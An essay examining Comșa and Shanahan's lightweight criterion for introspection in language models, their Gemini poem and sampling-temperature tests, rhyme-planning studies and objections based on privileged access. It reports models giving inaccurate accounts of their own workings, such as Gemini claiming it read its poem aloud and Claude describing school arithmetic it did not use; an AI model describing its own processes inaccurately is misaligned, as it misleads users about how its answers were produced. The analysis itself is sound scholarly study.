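# Comsa and Shanahan's lightweight criterion for introspection in large language models

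## What the criterion says and what it leaves out

Introspection usually means the way people learn about their own current thoughts, feelings and sensations. Philosophers have long disagreed about how it works in humans, and since large language models (LLMs) arrived, some have also asked whether a computer program can do anything that counts as introspection. An LLM is a neural network that learns to produce text from very large collections of text. The chat assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. If a user asks one of them how it reached an answer, or how sure it is, it will usually reply in the first person and at some length. Such a reply is a self-report, meaning any statement a language model makes about its own nature, workings or behaviour.

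The text used to train language models contains many self-reports written by people. People describe hesitating over a word or picturing a scene, and a model that has learned to continue such text can produce similar descriptions whether or not they match anything inside it. A fluent self-report may therefore be only imitation, or it may reflect actual introspection, since a system that can imitate introspection might also be capable of it. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan, both of Google DeepMind, offered a criterion for telling these cases apart. They call their conception "lightweight" because it does not require several things that philosophers have traditionally demanded of introspection.

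Their proposal depends on some details of how LLMs generate text. An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. At each step, the network takes its context window as input, which holds the user's prompt and whatever the model has written so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the window and runs the network again. The network does not change during the conversation. An engineer could therefore give one model's conversation to a second model, which would continue as if it had written the earlier replies itself.

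### Two views of human introspection

On the accounts that Comșa and Shanahan call orthodox, introspection is immediate and gives privileged access. It is immediate because nothing outside the mind comes between a person and their mental state, whereas sight depends on the outside world and the sense of where one's limbs are depends on the body. Access is privileged because people have a better way of learning about their own mental states than anyone else has. Comșa and Shanahan cite the philosopher David Armstrong, who described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010). They also cite the philosopher Alex Byrne, who uses the example of an itch in *Introspection and Evidence*. Someone else can find out about a person's itch from that person's behaviour, insect bite or say-so, but the person with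 the itch needs none of this evidence.

On the rival inferential account, people learn their own mental states by the same kind of inference they use on other people. Much of its support comes from psychology. In one of the studies that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson drew on in the 1970s, researchers asked shoppers why they had chosen a particular pair of stockings. The position of the stockings had influenced the choice, but the shoppers seemed unaware of this and denied it when the researchers suggested it. Across such studies, people's explanations of their own behaviour closely matched the guesses of outside observers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Introspection* describes such explanations as plausible but inaccurate rationalisations after the fact. In *How we know our minds* (1993), the psychologist Alison Gopnik drew on evidence from child development. Many three-year-olds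 misreport what they believed a moment ago, and they have similar difficulty with other people's beliefs. Gopnik inferred that children have to build a theory of the mind before they can identify their own beliefs or anyone else's.

Comșa and Shanahan side with the inferential account for language models and take no stand on humans. The two families of accounts are less distinct than they present them. Armstrong's scanner is separate from the state it scans, so it is a causal detector that could go wrong. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, summarise Byrne's view as a rule of inference: if P, believe that you believe that P. Nisbett, Wilson and Gopnik all left some room for a more direct kind of self-knowledge. Many philosophers also hold that a process which works equally well on other minds is not introspection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia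 of Philosophy treats this as a minimal condition on current usage. Comșa and Shanahan have thus modelled their criterion on accounts that some philosophers would not call accounts of introspection.

### The definition and its conditions

Comsa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it "accurately describes an internal state (or mechanism)" of the model that makes it, and does so "through a causal process that links" that state or mechanism to the report. They add that the report should give insight into the model's functioning on the basis of the model's internal activity at the time. Strictly, the "if" gives only a sufficient condition, but it is fair to read the condition as necessary too, because they later write that genuine introspection should involve a relevant causal connection.

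The criterion has four conditions. The model has to produce a self-report, so an internal process that produces no words does not qualify. The report has to concern an internal state or mechanism, where "internal" loosely means hidden from the user. The report has to be accurate. Finally, a causal process has to run from the state to the report at the time of reporting. "At the time of reporting" has to be read loosely, because a model writes one token at a time and a comment on a paragraph always comes after the paragraph. Comșa and Shanahan treat everything a model writes in one turn as a single operation by a single entity, so they kept each of their tests within one response.

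A model's report about itself can be true and still fail the causal condition. Suppose a company trains its model to tell users who ask what it is that it is a transformer (the type of network behind today's best-known chat assistants). The answer is true, but the model learned it from training examples that would have taught a network of some other design to say the same thing. The report fails the condition only if the condition requires more than some causal link, since being a transformer plays some causal part in every word the model produces. Requiring only some causal link would be too weak, which is presumably why Comșa and Shanahan refer in their closing discussion to a "relevant" connection. They do not define relevance, but the natural reading is that the state has to make a difference to the content of the report.

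Suppose a model's internal probability for an answer determines the confidence it expresses, but on the wrong scale, so that it gives its confidence as 95 per cent when the internal probability is 60 per cent. The model's self-report meets the causal condition, because the stated figure rises and falls with the internal probability, but it fails on accuracy.

Comșa and Shanahan's criterion is stricter than ordinary talk about people. Most philosophers allow that someone can introspect and get it wrong, but under this criterion a mistaken report is not introspective, however close its causal connection to the state it describes. That may be acceptable in a test for single reports. However, passing the test once reveals little about a model's general ability, because the definition sets no required success rate. Comșa and Shanahan describe their aim as conceptual and leave measurement to others.

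### "Internal" in place of "mental"

The criterion most closely resembles a definition that the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish published two years earlier. They define introspection as a process by which a system "represents its own current mental states" in a way that makes the information available for "online behavioural control", meaning control of what the system is doing now. A person who notices a strong temptation to start an argument and leaves the room has introspected in this sense. Kammerer and Frankish wanted a definition broad enough to cover animals, machines and aliens. The states must be mental, but the system need not represent them *as* mental, and it need only be able to use the information, whether or not it does.

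Comșa and Shanahan describe their framework as similar to Kammerer and Frankish's, but the two definitions have different requirements. Kammerer and Frankish (2023) require neither a report nor accuracy, and they explicitly allow for introspective devices that badly mischaracterise the states they detect. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) require both and drop the condition about behaviour. An animal that silently tracked its own uncertainty, and declined risky bets because of it, could introspect by the 2023 definition but not by the 2025 one, because it makes no report. Neither definition includes the stricter conditions on the causal route that Lindsey sets out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

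The more important change is from "mental states", Kammerer and Frankish's term, to "internal states". Comșa and Shanahan made it because people commonly associate mental states with consciousness, and they did not want their definition to imply it. Kammerer and Frankish had addressed the same worry differently. They considered an argument that only a system with genuine mental states can introspect, that genuine mental states require conscious experience, and that conscious experience appears to its owner as it really is. It would follow that anything that introspects is conscious and grasps its experience correctly. They reject the second and third steps, since both think that phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, is an illusion. For anyone the argument convinces, they suggest replacing "mental" states with "mental*" states, which function like mental states but involve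 no experience.

Replacing "mental*" with "internal" removes an unwanted implication of consciousness, but it also includes a much larger class of states. One state that Comșa and Shanahan have in mind is a model's sampling temperature, a number set from outside the network that controls how randomly the model chooses each next token. Temperature does not function like a belief or a pain, and hardly anyone would call it mental or mental*.

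### Immediacy, self-presence and consciousness

The criterion does not require immediacy, so it leaves out the traditional idea that a mind is directly aware of itself. Comșa and Shanahan do not deny that LLMs might have some more immediate mechanism, but a report can qualify as introspective without one.

Comsa and Shanahan deliberately set consciousness aside. They argue that research on humans often fails to distinguish two aspects of introspection: the felt character of the states a person becomes aware of, and the cognitive process, often in several steps, by which the person turns available information into a report. Their criterion concerns only the cognitive process, so they can accept a model's correct judgement of its own temperature as a minimal case of introspection while presuming that no experience accompanies it. They think developers should encourage such capacities for the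 sake of transparency and users' trust, and they suggest that research on humans might also benefit from separating the two aspects. Readers who think introspection simply is awareness of experience will object that the criterion leaves out introspection itself. Comsa and Shanahan have no argument against this objection, but they may not need one, since they are offering a working definition for machines.

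In *AI and Consciousness* (May 2026), Comșa is agnostic about whether AI systems could be conscious, and considers it highly unlikely that anyone will learn much by treating what a chatbot says about itself as a direct sign of experience. This applies to denials too. In March 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered "Are you conscious?" with a flat no. Comșa thinks the answer very probably came from post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a model responds, and not from any genuine self-assessment.

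Under the lightweight criterion, a model's trained denial that it has experiences is no more introspective than its trained statement that it is a transformer. Nobody can check whether the denial is accurate, either, because no one has an independent way of knowing whether a model has experiences. The criterion is usable only where an outsider can know the state independently, as an experimenter knows a model's temperature after setting it.

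### Is it too broad?

The complaint about breadth was first made against Kammerer and Frankish's definition of introspection. In *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, Stoljar parodied their definition with "bistrospection", which a system performs whenever it represents local restaurants in a way that lets it act on the information. Many things would count as bistrospection, but they would have nothing in common worth studying. Stoljar proposed limiting introspection to conscious mental states, and to processes distinct from the perception and inference we use on other people. Either limit would exclude a model that infers its temperature from its own prose.

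Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, raises a related objection about language models, and treats the definitions of Kammerer and Frankish and of Comșa and Shanahan as versions of one "lightweight account". Her example is a smart heating system. Thermostats in every room measure the temperature and communicate with one another to adjust it, the system sends updates to the owner's phone, and an AI assistant learns the household's habits and adjusts the settings to suit them. The system monitors itself in order to regulate itself, but Zakharova argues that none of this requires introspection. Sweating and the immune system are similar examples from the human body. If the account cannot distinguish introspection from such common processes, calling a language model introspective tells us very little about what it can do.

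She aims this mainly at Kammerer and Frankish's wording, and expects them to reply that a thermostat's states are not mental. She answers that, on their view, a system need not represent its states as mental, so the heating system and an introspecting mind could have identical mechanisms. Her answer seems too quick, because identical mechanisms can have different functions when they represent different things, and Kammerer and Frankish's condition concerns what the mechanism represents.

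Her next objection is stronger. If the thermostats' states happened to track a person's mental states closely, that person could "introspect" by reading the display. Kammerer and Frankish do want to exclude a scientist who studies her own mind through brain scans, but their reason is that present technology would not usually deliver the information in time to guide behaviour. That reason would not apply to a live display, which would deliver the information immediately.

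Comșa and Shanahan cannot reply that introspection applies only to mental states, because they have given up the word "mental". They require an accurate self-report instead. This excludes sweating and the immune system, which involve self-regulation but no report. It is less effective at excluding the heating system, which sends messages. A message about the temperature of a bedroom arguably describes the house rather than the system. But if the system also sends the position of its own valves, that message is accurate, concerns an internal state and results from that state.

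Many ordinary programs have a command that prints their current settings. The printed line correctly describes the program's own workings, and the stored setting causes it so directly that a different setting would have produced a different line. Comsa and Shanahan's definition excludes these programs only because it is restricted to LLMs. But an LLM could meet the definition in the same way if a developer gave it a tool that looks up its own settings and let it read out the result.

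Comșa and Shanahan could require that the report come from inference, which fits the account of human introspection they prefer. The settings command would then no longer meet the criterion, but neither would any direct mechanism inside a language model, and they expressly wanted to leave room for those. Alternatively, they could accept that the settings command meets the criterion. They already mention robots that estimate their own internal states, and remark that talk of introspection in such machines does not carry the same association with consciousness. Kammerer and Frankish use a personal computer monitoring its own memory use to illustrate a form of introspection that humans seem to lack.

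Accepting the result is better, but it concedes much of Zakharova's objection. The criterion is useful mainly for systems that learned to talk from people, where imitation is always a possible explanation, unlike with a settings command. For those systems, it helps separate reports that a model's own states produced from reports it picked up elsewhere. It does not distinguish systems that introspect from systems that merely keep track of themselves, and a report that passes it is no evidence of any richer capacity.

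## Two test cases: describing a poem and judging a temperature

Comșa and Shanahan applied their criterion to two exchanges with Google's Gemini models, versions 1.0 and 1.5, collected between October and December 2024. They chose representative outputs as illustrations, did not measure how often the models were right, and warned that other models might respond differently. Nobody outside Google can easily measure the Gemini models' accuracy now, because Google no longer offers these two versions through its API. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) therefore had to use other models when they retested the temperature task in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*.

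### The elephant poem

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model produced six rhyming lines, beginning with "Gentle giants, grey and grand", and then an account of its process in six numbered steps. According to this account, it had jotted down words about elephants, pictured a family of them on the savanna, included the trumpeting for its sound, and chosen "a simple AABB rhyme scheme". Finally, it had "read the poem aloud several times" and adjusted the wording until it felt right.

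A human poet might work this way, but Gemini had no means of reading anything aloud before it replied. Comșa and Shanahan take this false claim as a reason to doubt the rest of its account. They read some of the other steps more charitably. Thinking about the characteristics of elephants might correspond to the network's early layers representing those characteristics. Choosing a rhyme scheme might correspond to the first couplet's influence on later ones, since the model reads its own opening lines as it writes. Adjusting the wording might fit a model that reasons at length before it answers, though Gemini Pro 1.5 did not do this.

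Comsa and Shanahan still reject Gemini's account as a whole. They call it role play and think imitation of human self-reports explains it far better than a causal link between Gemini's internal states and what it wrote about them.

Two other poems in their appendix, both from Gemini 1.0, support this. They begin with the same two lines as the first poem, apart from the spelling of "grey". Since two versions of the model produced the same opening, it was probably the most likely continuation of the prompt, yet one of the model's accounts of its writing process again begins with a brainstorming step. In the other, the model describes replacing "grand" with "massive", but the poem contains "grand" and not "massive".

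But the verdict covers the whole account, and the criterion does not specify how much text makes up one self-report. Taken individually, the claims to have read aloud and jotted down words are inaccurate, because the model did neither. The claim to have thought about the characteristics of elephants is true on the charitable reading, but it seems to fail the causal condition, because a model could write it after any elephant poem, regardless of its internal processing.

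The remark about rhyme is harder to dismiss. The finished poem was in the context window when Gemini wrote its account, and the poem does rhyme in couplets. (Strictly, six lines of couplets make AABBCC, the label used in one of the Gemini 1.0 accounts for a poem of the same length.) If the lines had rhymed alternately, Gemini would probably have given the scheme as ABAB. A model that identifies the scheme from its own lines, and infers that it chose that scheme, bases its report on its own text. Comșa and Shanahan accept this kind of inference in the temperature case.

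"I chose AABB" is a claim about an internal state, because it implies that something inside the model settled the rhyme before the model produced the words. Comsa and Shanahan could reply that a rhyme scheme is visible on the page, but that applies only to a remark like "the poem rhymes AABB".

### Do models plan their rhymes?

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes one token at a time, but it sometimes starts working on a rhyme before it reaches the end of the line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Researchers found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that this result rests on a few examples from one closed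 model.

Maar and colleagues therefore tested 23 open models, including Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, at the end of first lines that required different rhymes. They then took the average difference in activations between two groups of lines and added it to the activations at the end of a new first line. In most of the models, the second line switched to the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. The words before the rhyme also changed. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

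Other teams found less planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, ran a similar test on Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In the larger models, they could change the final rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the models did little to fit the preceding words to the new rhyme.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a run that called for a different rhyme. This redirected the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Those models continued to rely on the last word of the first line. Yet in the largest of them, a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. A network can evidently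 contain information that it doesn't use, which matters for any criterion that depends on what caused a report.

So "I chose a rhyme scheme" is closer to the truth for some models than for others. None of these teams tested Gemini Pro 1.5 or asked a model to describe how it had rhymed, and planning one rhyme is less than choosing a scheme for a whole poem. Comșa and Shanahan doubted such descriptions partly because they imply intentional processes that an LLM probably lacks. The results weaken that reason, because some models do have something like a plan.

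That does not make the models' descriptions trustworthy. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one of which estimates the sum while another works out that it ends in 5. When asked how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, which the model presumably learned to describe from text. Gemini's remark about its rhyme scheme could be wrong in the same way, or a sound inference from the poem. Comșa and Shanahan's evidence does not show which, so it was premature to reject the remark along with the claim about reading aloud.

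### Three prompts about temperature

For their second case, Comșa and Shanahan wanted a state that people do not have, so that the model would have no human reports to copy. They chose the sampling temperature. At each step the network gives every possible next token a raw score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are then:

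| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 1.5 | 0.563 | 0.289 | 0.148 |

The ranking stays the same, but the least likely token's chance rises from about one in 60 to about one in 7. The effect builds up over a sentence. If ten tokens in a row had these scores, the software would pick the most likely token every time in about 24 per cent of runs at a temperature of 0.5, and in about 0.3 per cent of runs at 1.5. Text therefore tends to be predictable at low temperatures and odd at high ones, where it can become gibberish.

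Comșa and Shanahan used Gemini Pro 1.0 for the temperature test because its outputs varied more with temperature than those of Gemini Pro 1.5. The model accepts temperatures from 0 to 2, and they took 0.5 as low and 1.5 as high. Developers set the temperature when they call the model, so it could not have learned the current value in training, but it could have learned from its training text what temperature is and what text from high and low settings looks like.

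Comsa and Shanahan first asked the model to estimate its sampling temperature. At the default setting of 1, it usually replied that it did not have one, but said that "traditional language models" did. Sometimes it took the question to be about body temperature.

They then reminded the model that it was an LLM with a sampling temperature, and asked whether this was high or low. At the low setting, the model listed the typical signs of each and estimated its own temperature as "relatively low". It cited its recent responses as evidence, but it does not appear to have given any before this one, so the correct answer may have been a guess. At the high setting, the same prompt produced a rambling reply that denied having a temperature, mentioned "shadow parameters" and gave no estimate.

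The prompt that worked asked the model to write a short sentence about elephants, then a short paragraph on whether its temperature was high or low given that sentence, and then a verdict of HIGH or LOW. At the low temperature, the model wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called the sentence simple and factual, and answered LOW. At the high temperature, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", remarked on the unconventional imagery, and answered HIGH.

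### From temperature to verdict

Comșa and Shanahan describe a causal chain in which the temperature influences the style of the sample sentence, and the model reasons about that style and reports its conclusion. They also argue that an accurate report must have a causal connection to the current temperature. This doesn't follow when there are only two possible answers, since a model that always wrote LOW would be right at every low setting. The model's verdict changed when the setting changed, which is better evidence of a causal connection.

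Comșa and Shanahan's appendix adds ten more replies at the high setting, eight ending in HIGH and two in LOW. They selected these samples and deliberately included the two errors, so the split does not imply 80 per cent accuracy.

The samples are more useful for seeing how the model reached its verdicts. One of the errors followed the sentence "All montane african elephants prefer the grassland ecobiome", which the model judged short and simple. Another sentence, about mother elephants protecting every baby in the herd, is at least as plain, but the model answered HIGH after its reflection became nonsense. In a third reply, the model misspelled much of its sentence, described it in equally garbled prose as specific and objective, and still answered HIGH, although that description supports the opposite verdict. The garbled text may have produced the verdict with little help from the stated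 reasoning, in which case the causal chain ran through the model's output but bypassed the reasoning.

Temperature also affects the verdict, because the software draws that word at the same setting. Suppose the correct verdict is HIGH and the network scores it 2 points above LOW, with no other candidates. By the formula, the software picks HIGH about 79 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1.5. At 0.5, where the correct verdict is LOW, it would pick LOW about 98 per cent of the time with the same lead. Some of the mistakes at high temperature could therefore occur even though the network gave the correct verdict the higher score.

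The task is also hard because a single sentence is poor evidence of variance. In its LLM literacy series, the University of New Mexico explains that temperature controls variance and warns against thinking of temperature as a dial for creativity. Gemini looked for imaginative wording, which a prompt or topic can also produce.

### Is temperature an internal state?

In the formula, the temperature is applied to scores the network has already computed. Kind (2025) makes a similar point in *Raising the Bar for LLM Introspection*, where temperature takes effect when the software samples a token, after the network has run. Given the same text, the network computes the same scores whether the temperature is 0.5 or 1.5. Its computation differs only after the software has drawn a different token, which the network then processes like any other text.

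Comșa and Shanahan loosely use "internal" to mean hidden from the user, which does little to make the temperature count as internal in these tests. Someone chatting with Gemini in an app does not normally see the temperature, but here the users were Comșa and Shanahan, who had set it themselves.

A more important question is what counts as part of the LLM. If the LLM is only the network, temperature is part of its surroundings, and Gemini inferred it from its effect on the output. If the LLM includes the software that samples the tokens, temperature is one of its own settings. The wider definition is reasonable, because a network without a sampling step produces only scores and cannot report anything. But it gives Comșa and Shanahan a rather weak success, since the state in question is a number that someone entered.

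A model's report of its own uncertainty would make a better test. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could generate several answers to the same question without showing them to the user, measure how similar they are, and report low confidence if they disagree. At a fixed temperature, the spread of the answers depends on the scores the network computes for that question, so the report would concern the network's own state even on the narrow reading. They propose this as a plausible extension but did not try it.

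### Who is reporting?

Since any model can continue another's transcript, it is not obvious whose state a self-report describes. Comșa and Shanahan raise this worry themselves, writing that each turn of a conversation in effect starts a new instance of the model. If an instance reports on something from an earlier turn, it may be describing another instance's state, and the report may not be introspective.

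This is why Comsa and Shanahan kept each test within one response, which they count as a single operation. They regard token-by-token generation as simply how the system produces a complete text from the point of view of one entity, the conversational agent. They claim to have only partly answered the worry, and add that human memory is also prone to error and influenced by social context.

A single response isn't as natural a unit as this suggests. The network runs once for every token, both within a turn and across turns, and a developer can write the beginning of a response for the model. Kind imagines a model at high temperature whose response already contains the plain sentence about the largest land animals and the reasoning that it must come from a low setting. The model adds only the final word, LOW, which is false. The example shows that the model would have answered the same way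 about a sentence it had not written. It does not overturn Comșa and Shanahan's results, because as far as anyone knows, nobody interfered with Gemini's responses in this way.

Zakharova goes further and denies that a large language model has a subject that could introspect. She argues that introspection takes time, so one subject has to last long enough both to have a mental state and to make a judgement about it. She draws on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that chatbots create the illusion that a user is talking to one persistent being. Different parts of the network may handle successive steps of the conversation, and copies of those parts may run in several data centres.

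She then turns to the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of persons, which does not require a self beyond a person's experiences. For Parfit, "relation R" links the earlier and later stages of a person. It consists of psychological connections such as memories and lasting beliefs and desires, or overlapping chains of them, with the right kind of cause. Zakharova argues that LLMs fail even this test, because only a written record, which the system rereads each time, connects the steps of a conversation. She compares the model's self-reports to the diary of a fictional character, which may be full of introspective prose even though the character does not exist and has never introspected. The idea that a chatbot plays a character is Shanahan's own. He and Comșa use it to dismiss the account of the poem, but Zakharova's argument would apply equally to the temperature report.

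Her use of Parfit is open to question. In *Reasons and Persons* he held that, for what matters in survival, any cause could be the right kind of cause, so a text file would seem to qualify. The difficulty would then be whether a language model has beliefs and desires for the file to connect.

Activations also link one step to later ones. When Gemma-3-27B writes the second line of a couplet, for example, it takes the rhyme from its activations at the line break. Zakharova could answer that the network would compute the same activations again from the same text, so the record still carries everything. Comșa and Shanahan can say that their criterion doesn't mention a subject. It requires the state and the report to belong to the same LLM, and in their tests both did.

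Zakharova acknowledges that some will find her demand for persistence too strong, because a subject that existed only during a single run of the network could conceivably still introspect. That possibility does little to show that Gemini introspected in the temperature case. Gemini ran once for each token of its sentence, its reflection and its verdict, so a momentary subject that produced the word HIGH would have been judging a sentence that earlier subjects had written.

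## Whether introspection needs access that others lack

Gemini judged its sampling temperature by reading a sentence it had just written, and anyone else could have read the same sentence. For Song and colleagues and for Zakharova, this is enough to rule out introspection. Their shared argument goes roughly like this:

1. The model judges its temperature from the text in its context window.
2. A person or another model could make the same judgement from the same text, and make it just as well.
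3. Introspection gives its owner a way of knowing that others lack.
4. So the model's judgement is not introspection.

Comșa and Shanahan accept step 1, since they write that the temperature and the report are connected through the context window. They have little reason to deny step 2, so the dispute is about step 3.

Song and colleagues illustrate the argument with a thermometer. A person wakes up, someone shows her a thermometer with her temperature on it, and she reports the number. Her report is accurate, and the state of her body caused it. But hardly anyone would call this introspection, because whoever held the thermometer could have reported the same number.

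Zakharova imagines a person who writes a paragraph about elephants and then tries to work out, from the text alone, whether she felt confident or anxious while writing it. If the paragraph is disordered, she may conclude that she was anxious. She may well be right, and the anxiety may have caused the disorder. But a stranger could reason the same way about the same paragraph. This example is harder for Comșa and Shanahan than the thermometer report, which might seem odd only because body temperature, unlike anxiety, is not a mental state.

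Byrne distinguishes two senses of "access that others lack". One is a method that works only in one's own case, as with feeling an itch. The other is a method that is more likely to produce knowledge than the methods people use to learn about one another. Song and colleagues base their definition on greater reliability, while Zakharova's argument concerns the kind of information a judgement uses.

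### A definition by comparison

Song and colleagues would count a process as introspection if it gives information about an AI system's internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. They assume the third party has no special knowledge of the situation. They argue on practical grounds that if a model's self-reports are no better than the judgements of an outside evaluator who reads the same transcript, developers may as well ask the evaluator.

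The definition depends heavily on its mention of computational cost. A network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the text it reads together determine its activations, so anyone who has both can recompute them. This takes a lot of computation, but nothing in an ordinary run of an open model is private in the way an itch is.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) proposes a condition for testing privileged access that shows why the amount of computation matters. A researcher derives a label y from a model's hidden states h(t), its activations on the input t, and asks the model to report the label. The condition requires the mutual information I(h(t); y), which measures how much the hidden states reveal about the label, to be high, and I(t; y), the same measure for the input, to be low. Taken literally, no untampered network can meet this condition, because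 the input determines the hidden states and the hidden states determine the label, which makes the two quantities equal. Singh and colleagues presumably mean that nobody could easily recover the label from the input, and a limit on computation expresses this directly.

Under this definition, no ordinary run could count as introspection if a third party may run a copy of the model on exactly the same context window, because the copy will do as well with the same amount of computation. The clause about special knowledge may be meant to exclude such copies, but it does not clearly do so.

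Under this standard, whether a system introspects also depends on what tools other people have. If someone invented a cheap scanner that detected itches better than people do, people would no longer be introspecting their itches, although nothing in them had changed. The standard is therefore strange as an account of what introspection is. It makes more sense as a rule for deciding when a self-report is worth having, which is the purpose Song and colleagues give for it.

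Other researchers have nevertheless taken similar positions. Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, finds the definition more compelling than Comșa and Shanahan's, and connects it with his own requirement that a report not depend on text the model has already produced. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* also defines privileged access by comparison with a second model, which gets equal resources for training and running and has access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

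### Retesting the temperature reports

In 2025, Song and colleagues tried the temperature task on four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their first study, they asked each model to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (fish-like creatures from the *Warcraft* games), and then judge the temperature. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with three runs each.

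The verdicts depended more on the requested style than on the temperature. After a "crazy" sentence, the models generally reported a high temperature across the whole range of actual temperatures, and after a factual sentence they generally reported a low one.

This confirms that the models judge the temperature by style, as Comșa and Shanahan had said from the start, and shows that they do it badly. The request for a crazy sentence was in the context window, and a careful reader would have taken it into account, just as someone shouting over loud music should not conclude that she is angry. The mistake is therefore partly one of reasoning, and either better reasoning or better access to the temperature would have prevented it.

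The second study compared three ways of judging the temperature. In self-reflection, a model judged its own sentence. In within-model prediction, the same model judged the sentence as an outside reader, and in across-model prediction a different model did so. Zakharova had suggested a comparison of this kind. Accuracy was no better than chance, and self-reflection had no advantage, so neither the original model nor the outside one could infer the temperature from the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes the result less exactly, as showing that an outside model can.

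The lack of a self-advantage was predictable. Let T be the temperature, X all the text a model has written before its verdict, and V the verdict the network favours once it has read that text. The temperature reaches the network only through the text, so T → X → V, and it follows that

I(T; V) ≤ I(T; X)

The network's favoured verdict cannot contain more information about the temperature than the text does, and an ideal outside reader could extract all of that information. A model could therefore judge its temperature better than other readers only by reading the text better. Because the network has no access to its temperature except through the text, the second study is good evidence against this example of introspection but very weak evidence about other internal states.

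The comparison was also uneven, because the models reflected on their own text at the temperature under test but made predictions as outside readers at a temperature of 0. At high temperatures, this could hurt self-reflection, since the reasoning may become less coherent and sampling may select a final word other than the model's most probable one. It could also help, since the reflection is more text generated at the tested temperature and so provides further evidence of it, which an outside reader's reflection at 0 does not. Switching the writers to a temperature of 0 before they reflected would have removed both differences.

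The chance-level accuracy is a more serious problem for Comșa and Shanahan than the missing self-advantage, because their criterion requires accuracy. The newer models may have had less evidence to work from than Gemini Pro 1.0, which Comșa and Shanahan picked for its varied writing. Still, if a model is right no more often than chance, its correct verdicts are luck. A lucky verdict would meet the criterion as worded, as long as the temperature helped to cause it. Comșa and Shanahan would do better to require a process that is usually accurate.

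Song and colleagues are less convincing on causation. They grant that the verdicts were somewhat sensitive to temperature, but also say that their results undermine the idea of a causal process from temperature to report. If changing the temperature changes the verdicts at all, there is such a process. The results undermine only the claim that it is strong enough to make the reports dependable.

No one appears to have rerun the temperature task in 2026. Song and colleagues' paper is on the programme of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, but its abstract is unchanged since August 2025. Outsiders could not repeat the test on many recent models because those models offer no control over temperature. According to *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 33 of 205 catalogued models lack this control, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from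 Opus 4.7 onward.

Outsiders can detect a model's sampling temperature if they collect enough of its output, rather than a single sentence. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a statistical test that detects departures from a default temperature of 0.5 in the responses of two small open models.

### "Is it me?"

Zakharova's version of the objection rests on a feature of some first-person judgements that philosophers call immunity to error through misidentification, and does not depend on how accurate anyone is. Coliva and Palmira (2024), in *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*, explain this feature with the example of a man who sees crossed legs in a mirror and judges "My legs are crossed". If the legs belong to someone else, he has made an error of misidentification. If he judges by feel instead, he can still be wrong about the crossing,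 since one calf may only be brushing against the other knee, but he cannot be wrong about whose legs he is feeling.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker gave the standard definition in 1968. A statement "a is F" is open to this error if a speaker could know that some particular thing is F and go wrong only by mistaking that thing for a. Shoemaker held that people's non-inferential judgements about their own psychological states are never open to it. Someone who reports a toothache may really have a pain in the gum, but she cannot sensibly ask, "Someone has a toothache, but is it me?" Gareth Evans extended the immunity to some judgements about the body, such as the one about crossed legs. He thought these judgements were immune because they rest on information received in a way that can only concern the person receiving it.

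Zakharova argues that a language model's report of its own temperature uses the wrong kind of information. The model bases its report on text, and the same text could have come from a user or another model, so the question "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?" arises.

Shoemaker later allowed that ordinary memories are immune to error about whose past is being remembered only as a matter of fact. In our world nobody's memories come from another person's past, although one can imagine brain surgery that would change this. A chatbot rereading its side of a conversation lacks even this weaker immunity, because developers can and do write parts of a model's response.

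This may not disqualify the report. Shoemaker claimed immunity for *non-inferential* judgements, but on the inferential account that Comșa and Shanahan prefer, people work out their own states from evidence, some of which could in principle concern someone else. Requiring immunity therefore assumes that introspection is not inference, which is the point in dispute. Zakharova acknowledges that philosophers disagree over whether introspection must have this immunity, but she does not answer the inferential account separately.

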